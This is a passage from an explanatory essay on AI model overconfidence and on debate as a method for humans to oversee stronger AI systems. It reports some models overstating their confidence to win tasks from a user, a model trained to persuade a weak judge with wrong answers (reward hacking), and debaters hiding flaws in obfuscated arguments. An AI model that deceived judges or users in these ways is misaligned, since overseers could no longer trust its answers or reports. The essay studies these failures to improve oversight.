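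Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models act on this confidence. They offered each model a series of nine even-money bets on itself, in the form of contracts that paid $1 if it solved a coding problem and cost it $1 if it failed. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, even though it could see the earlier contracts and their results. The models' decisions about which contracts to accept were fairly rational given those estimates. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, but its stated confidence fell only slightly, so it became more selective without becoming much better calibrated.

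Overconfidence shows some signs of declining. On a set of 1,140 coding problems, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models were less overconfident, although GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. More recently, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents manage their working time, compared models' predictions of their own scores with their actual scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, while Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own.

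These results suggest that overconfidence about tasks is shrinking in some models, but the tests differ too much to establish a trend. Measured overconfidence also depends on how hard the tasks are. A model that always gives itself a 75% chance will look 53 points overconfident if it solves 22% of the problems, and calibrated on average if it solves 75%. Models can therefore seem better calibrated because they have become more capable. This can't happen in a contest between equals, because each wins half the time on average however capable they both become. Better calibration on coding tasks is thus only weak evidence of better calibration in debates.

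There is less evidence from markets. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders traded more when their beliefs about an asset's value were further apart, as human traders do. Under Milgrom and Stokey's theorem, private information alone shouldn't cause this. We can't work out from this result how much the two sides of a trade expected to gain in total, so we can't calculate an excess.

### Training

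One explanation for the overconfidence is post-training, in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a chat assistant by training it on example answers and ratings of its responses. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six models before and after this stage. They showed each model the four possible answers to a multiple-choice question one at a time and asked how likely each was to be correct. Only one answer could be right, but the percentages added up to well over 100%. A single model can therefore give probabilities that add up to more than 100% even without an opponent, which a logical inductor would eventually stop doing.

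Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the root of the problem, but their figures support a more limited claim. When the models had to state their confidence as a percentage, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was already about 39 points before post-training, and it rose to about 61 points afterward. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters A, B, C and D before post-training were off by only 4 to 10 points, but the debaters had to state their confidence as a percentage.

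The earlier 39 points could come partly from the training data. Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models may imitate the way people express confidence in writing. That would fit the results for human debaters, whose estimates Prasad and Nguyen say averaged 65% in Meer and Van Wesep's data. People's estimates varied much more from debate to debate than the models' did, though. A model could also give inaccurate percentages because it has had little training in turning its uncertainty into a number.

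Preference training, the part of post-training that uses ratings of responses, could plausibly worsen overconfidence. Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that the systems that score a model's responses often favour confident ones, whether or not they are correct. A model trained to get high scores would then learn to sound confident. However, comparing models before and after all of post-training can't separate this effect from the effect of training on example answers.

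### Taking a side

A debating model might also be overconfident because it is playing an advocate and stays in character when it places its bet. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar effect outside debate. They placed the same answer in either the model's own earlier message or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The average stated probability was 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The researchers had supplied all the answers, both right and wrong, so the model had no better reason to believe an answer in one position than in the other.

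This resembles the effect of assigning human debaters to sides at random, but is about three times as large. If a debating model and its opponent were each 18 points too confident in their own speeches, this alone would create an excess of 0.36. That figure is only a rough guide, because the experiment used fairly small models and exam questions. The experiment also suggests a simple remedy, which worked on those questions: presenting the model's own answer as if the user had written it, then asking for the estimate.

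Estimates made during long tasks also fit this explanation. Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their chances during a task, and all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues asked for an assessment of an agent's unfinished work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

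Taking a side can't fully explain the overconfidence, though. The reviewers who judged finished code had no side to defend, and they still overestimated success by 34 to 55 points. They were overconfident even when a different company's model had written the code.

Models may also deliberately report more confidence than they have. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model learned its true chance of getting each task right, then reported its confidence to a user, who decided whether to give it the task for a fee. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true chances were low. This is less likely to explain models' confidence in the debates, because most of the bets were private and models bet no higher when their opponents could see the bets.

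### Failing to weigh the other side

The effect of the red-team prompt suggests that debating models don't pay enough attention to their opponents' arguments unless asked to. A similar prompt helped with code. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. One reviewer had given a faulty patch an 85% chance after noting that it looked like the surrounding code. With the new prompt, the reviewer found that a later step would discard the data the patch was supposed to add, and lowered the estimate to 25%.

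A model can lower its estimate without having noticed more. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell by about 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, so the prompt made it more pessimistic but no better at telling good code from bad. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failures than for successes, though the difference could be due to chance. The red-team prompt might likewise have led debaters to bet lower without helping them see which side was ahead.

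Doing badly also seems to do little to reduce models' overconfidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a two-year study in which people and chatbots predicted their scores on a task and estimated them again afterwards. People who had overestimated their scores became somewhat less overconfident, while the chatbots tended, if anything, to become more overconfident, even after doing poorly.

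Models trained to reason at length before answering were no better calibrated than others in the debates, and Barkan and colleagues found that such models were no better at predicting their success on long coding tasks. If limited computation were the main cause of the overconfidence, more thinking should help. These comparisons are imperfect because reasoning models differ from the others in more than thinking time, but they make it harder to attribute the overconfidence to models running out of time before they reached the opponent's best reply.

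## What do the agreement results imply for a human judging a debate between AI systems?

The agreement results apply to partners who tell each other their real estimates. In an AI debate, two opponents each try to win over a judge who knows less than either of them, so she can't use those results to decide how far to trust what they say. Debate has its own theorems, which depend on whether each debater can find the mistakes in the other's argument.

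### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to check directly. Two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each system for winning, so the game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

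A debate can stay short because the debaters follow one line of argument instead of setting out every consideration. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^200. Anna gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Ben says which. Anna then splits that half in two, Ben picks the part he thinks she has miscounted, and so on. After 200 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does only some arithmetic and this one test, even though the range holds about 10^60 numbers.

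Like chess, this game has a value, because Anna can force a win if her total is right and Ben can if it is wrong. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can work this way for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. For each of these problems, a judge running a fast algorithm can reach the right verdict if both debaters play perfectly. If the same judge heard from only one system, they could check only answers that come with a short proof.

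The judge doesn't have to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits a judge must inspect. Suppose a circuit of about a million (2^20) simple logic gates could work out the answer. Anna writes down the output of every gate, and Ben points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads the 20 bits that identify this gate, then Anna's values for its output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. More generally, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

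Both theorems assume a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Ben has to know which half Anna miscounted, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes would take him about 2^100 steps. They call their complexity results "analogies only" and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with human judges and trained models.

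### Partners and opponents

The agreement model and debate differ in four assumptions.

| Assumption | Partners in the agreement model | Opponents in a debate | Consequence for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | Each states a real estimate | Each says whatever will help it win | She can rely on a statement only if the opponent could expose it as false |
| Common prior | Both start from the same probabilities | The judge may start from different ones | The PSPACE theorem doesn't use probabilities, but her existing beliefs may still sway her verdict |
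| Ability to simulate the other side | Each can work out what the other must have seen | The judge can't simulate systems that know more than she does | She can't work out what a statement reveals about the speaker's knowledge |
| Shared aim | Both want accurate estimates | Each wants the judge to pick its answer | Each looks for the other's mistakes and hides its own |

Dishonest reports matter most when the judge also can't simulate the debaters. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and ten documents bear on it. Each document supports the claim with probability 70% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, independently of the others. Anna and Ben have read all ten documents, seven of which support the claim, and the judge has read none.

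If an honest partner told the judge that seven of the ten documents support the claim, she would correctly put its probability at 97%. If the partner instead drew three documents at random and all three supported the claim, she should put it at 93%. But suppose Anna is arguing for the claim and chooses which three to show. She could find three supporting documents almost every time if the claim were true, and 62% of the time if it were false, so the judge should put the probability at only about 62%. If the judge forgets that Anna chose the documents, she will put it at 93%. If Ben then shows her the three documents that oppose the claim, she should return to 50%, although both debaters know that the count is seven to three.

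A different rule fixes this without requiring anyone to be honest. Anna labels all ten documents as supporting or opposing the claim, and Ben may challenge one label. The judge opens that document, and Anna loses if she labelled it wrongly, so her best strategy is to label every document correctly. The judge can then reach 97% after reading at most one document. This works because Ben knows the documents well enough to spot any false label and the judge can check the label he challenges.

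Aaronson's limit on the number of announcements covers only honest speakers with a common prior, so it doesn't limit how long a judge must listen to opponents. Conversation calibration seems more promising, since a judge with a long record could learn how often claims prove true after an advocate shows three good documents. But she would need to find out the right answers, and people want AI debate mainly for questions whose answers they can't find out.

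### Evidence that someone has chosen

To get from 93% to 62%, the judge had to reason about how Anna selected the documents. This is the standard Bayesian treatment of filtered evidence, which is evidence that someone has chosen to show and that may mislead even if every part of it is true. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that no listener with limited computation can always reason this way. According to this argument, a Bayesian listener can't meet all four of these conditions:

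- The listener gives some probability to every list of statements that a program could generate.
- The listener believes that whatever the speaker says is true.
- The listener's probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than one.
- A program could calculate the listener's probabilities.

To see why, suppose the speaker may be listing the theorems of ordinary arithmetic one by one. After enough theorems, the listener can become more than 50% sure of this. The listener must then give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those the speaker hasn't reached. Every statement that arithmetic refutes must get less than 50%, because its negation is a theorem. A program that calculated these probabilities could therefore separate every theorem from every refutable statement, which no program can do. The listener may find it easy to predict the speaker's next remark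 and still be unable to work out what all the remarks together imply.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches a proof. The result also concerns a trusted speaker who never stops talking, so it applies to a debate of a few rounds only by analogy. But distrusting the speaker doesn't obviously make the judge's task easier, because she then also has to consider which statements are false. Demski suggests that a logical inductor would learn to react properly to filtered evidence without modelling its source, since traders could profit if it reacted improperly. Like the inductor's other guarantees, this one would help only in the long run.

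### When neither debater can find the flaw

A judge can avoid reasoning about the debaters' motives if each debater can always show her where the other went wrong. Experiments with human debaters in 2020 cast doubt on whether debaters can always do this. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

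They illustrate it with formal logic. Anna wants to defend a false claim F. She picks an unrelated statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false, but nobody knows which. She can use another such statement to split each of them in two in a similar way, and exactly one of the four parts will be false. After 20 rounds of splitting, her argument has about a million steps and a single flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of them.

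If the judge checks only the step that Ben challenges, the check has about one chance in a million of exposing Anna. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical to the judge, because any step he was likely to check would be correct in both. The judge could instead reject any long argument when the opponent insists that it contains a flaw somewhere, but then a dishonest Ben could defeat true claims. Under either rule, the same side wins whether the claim is true or false.

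Anna and Ben can both predict this, so under the first rule Anna puts her chance of winning at 99.9999% and Ben puts his at 0.0001%. The excess is zero and both are perfectly calibrated, but the judge can't learn anything about the claim from their chances of winning. Honest partners would agree at once that F is false, because both already know it. They wouldn't have to find the flaw, since neither would demand proof from the other.

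The logical example proves that such arguments exist. Barnes and Christiano had less formal evidence that they arise in practice. They could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they found that honest arguments could be just as long and just as easy to upset with a single error. They conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only claims in a class called MA. For these claims, a debater could write out a complete argument that a fast checker, possibly using random choices, could verify. MA is believed to be much smaller than PSPACE.

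### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol in which the sceptical debater no longer has to find the flaw in the other's argument. Anna, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Ben, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Anna then picks a probability that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Anna has hidden a flaw where even she can't find it, Ben can spread his doubt over all the subclaims, and she won't be able to point to a probability that is clearly wrong.

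Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Ben can produce probabilities that Anna can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does. He is like a logical inductor, whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, except that he only has to guard against one trader, Anna. This is an analogy, and the proof doesn't use logical induction. An honest estimator like Ben then wins on average against a dishonest prover like Anna, even if her argument is obfuscated.

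An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability that the conclusion holds. An argument with a million steps, all of which must be correct, is very unstable. If Ben lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9999% and treats errors as independent, the chance that the whole argument is correct falls to 37%. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims whose only practical proofs are unstable. The first version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

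The guarantee still had two weaknesses, because it held only on average over many questions and Ben's best strategy depended on Anna's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Ben can either pick a subclaim to debate further or show that Anna's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Honest play is then each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does.

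Suppose Anna claims that a statistical method is sound because most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. She says two thirds do. If the claim is false, no more than half do, so at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting the method are wrongly labelled. If Ben randomly picks one of the papers she counts, he has at least a 25% chance of catching her. But if she says 50 out of 99 support the method, a single wrong label could reverse the result, and a random pick might catch her only one time in 50. Ben can then object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

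Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example because Ben's chance is one in four. If the debate goes d levels deep, his chance of reaching a flawed subclaim is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs somewhat more than ρ^d debates to be almost sure of finding one. With ρ = 4 and five levels, ρ^d is 1,024, far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion subclaims produced by splitting every claim into 99 parts five times. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it relies only on human verdicts and uses no information about how people reach them. In the circuit example, 23 bits were enough only because Ben always knew where to point.

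### What the debaters' confidence is worth

In the original proposal, a debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Overconfident debaters will rarely resign, and the models in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment became more confident as their debates went on. A fixed number of rounds ensures that the debate ends, but the judge loses the information a resignation would have given her.

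The judge could still learn something from the debaters' stated confidence if it varied between debates. Suppose a long record shows that each debater overstates its chances by 30 points. If Anna says 90% and Ben says 70%, the judge could correct these to 60% and 40%. If both say 80% every time, she learns nothing. Even the corrected figures are only chances of winning, which can be unrelated to the truth, as in an obfuscated argument. And if the judge lets stated confidence influence her verdict, both debaters have a reason to exaggerate.

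Scored bets could remove that reason. Barnes and Christiano considered a subclaim with a 98% chance of being true. Ben says 98% and Anna says 99.99%. If the debater whose number is closer to the outcome wins the round, Anna wins 98% of the time. They therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by stating their real probabilities. With a logarithmic rule, Anna scores 0.02 points more than Ben when the subclaim is true and 5.3 points less when it is false, so she averages about 0.09 points less than he does.

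The rule works only if the debaters respond to the score. Raising the prize for accuracy tenfold didn't clearly reduce human debaters' bias, although training a model on its score might have more effect than offering a person a prize. The judge also needs an outcome to score the bets against. If she uses her own verdict, the debaters will learn to predict her rather than the truth. Scoring them on subclaims that she can check will teach them to predict facts, but this does little against obfuscation. When an argument has one flaw in a million steps, a debater who gives each step a 99.99999% chance of being right loses, on average, less than two millionths of a point per step to one who correctly says 99.9999%.

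### Would different aims serve the judge better?

The debaters' opposed aims can also make it harder for them to learn what the judge considers correct. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that earlier theorems assume the debaters already know how the judge will respond. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from her verdicts over many rounds. They prove that in some cases opposed debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The result for cooperating debaters assumes that they raise objections in good faith, so it is useful only if the judge already has reason to trust them.

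Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. For some problems, the best non-random learners make d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k if she is wrong k times. For d = 10 and k = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner normally sees the correct answers, 100 wrong labels need cause only somewhat more than 100 mistakes.

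Competition can also help a user whose advisers have aims besides winning. Suppose a doctor consults two AI systems made by rival drug companies. Each system aims to help the patient recover and to get its own company's drug prescribed. One company's sale is the other's loss, so averaging the two systems' aims cancels out the sales and leaves only the patient's recovery. Collina and colleagues study the general condition that some weighted average of the advisers' aims, with no negative weights, is close to the user's own.

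If a change in the advice would improve the doctor's results, it would also raise the weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, so at least one adviser would gain from it. Now suppose any single adviser could lead the doctor to the best decision. If she were deciding badly, at least one adviser would gain by correcting her, so the situation couldn't be an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

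The theorem assumes that the advisers commit to rules of conversation and that the user knows these rules and reasons perfectly from them, which nobody could do with a large language model. A second result covers a user who honestly reports how good each option seems and then usually picks the best. A third covers a user who tests every adviser and then relies only on the one that serves her best. This last result requires no assumptions about how the user's information relates to the advisers', but she must be able to measure her results.

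None of this applies to a pure debate, where each debater's payoff depends on which answer the judge chooses, not on whether it is correct. Any weighted average of the two payoffs is therefore either constant or favours one side, and never favours a correct verdict as such. So the judge has to rely on the debaters' ability to refute each other.

### Experiments with judges

Early experiments had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, found that when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found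 that AI debaters could help weaker AI judges in the same situation. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Among those who read a debate and then judged the question debated, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard from a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but guessing would have been right half the time, so judgments that are 57.6% accurate are still a poor basis for training an AI system.

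More confident judges were more often correct. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61.3% judged correctly. This rose to 74.0% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, and to 75.0% among those at 85 or more. If we read these ratings as probabilities, the most confident judges were still overconfident by at least 10 points. Michael and colleagues had proposed giving judges calibration training and continuous feedback.

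AI judges benefited less consistently. When Carro and colleagues gave them no false beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, with the stronger model in each pair as debater and the weaker one as judge. One debater proposed a solution, and the other, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

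In the same experiment, rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference. A short exchange was enough, as in the agreement theorems, but for a different reason. The judge could see the problem and the proposed solution, so once the critic pointed to a specific error, she only had to check it. The critic also didn't have to oppose a solution it thought was right, which makes it more like an honest partner than a debater.

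Getting several judges to agree doesn't necessarily help. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they reached a consensus. The panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% after the discussion, partly because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. Human judges did best without discussion. When the researchers combined their separate votes and gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after.

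Training gives the debaters many opportunities to exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to convince the judge with wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

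This worked only after they limited the length of critiques, to 150 words or fewer. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The game was still zero-sum despite this flaw. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that a debater can also shift human judges' verdicts by triggering a cognitive bias, and proposes that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they choose a winner.

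Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is also difficult to test, because a debater who defends a false answer may believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, therefore asked four models for their own views on 145 moral and other subjective questions before having them debate both sides. The models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But another model, comparing individual arguments, rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The models also often chose to defend a position they didn't hold if the researchers' description of the judge suggested the judge would favour it.

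Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the claim about lying. But the judge was also a language model, and when the debaters spoke simultaneously, it picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would have won more often when arguing for those beliefs, even if lying were no harder than telling the truth. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the more persuasive side was correct.
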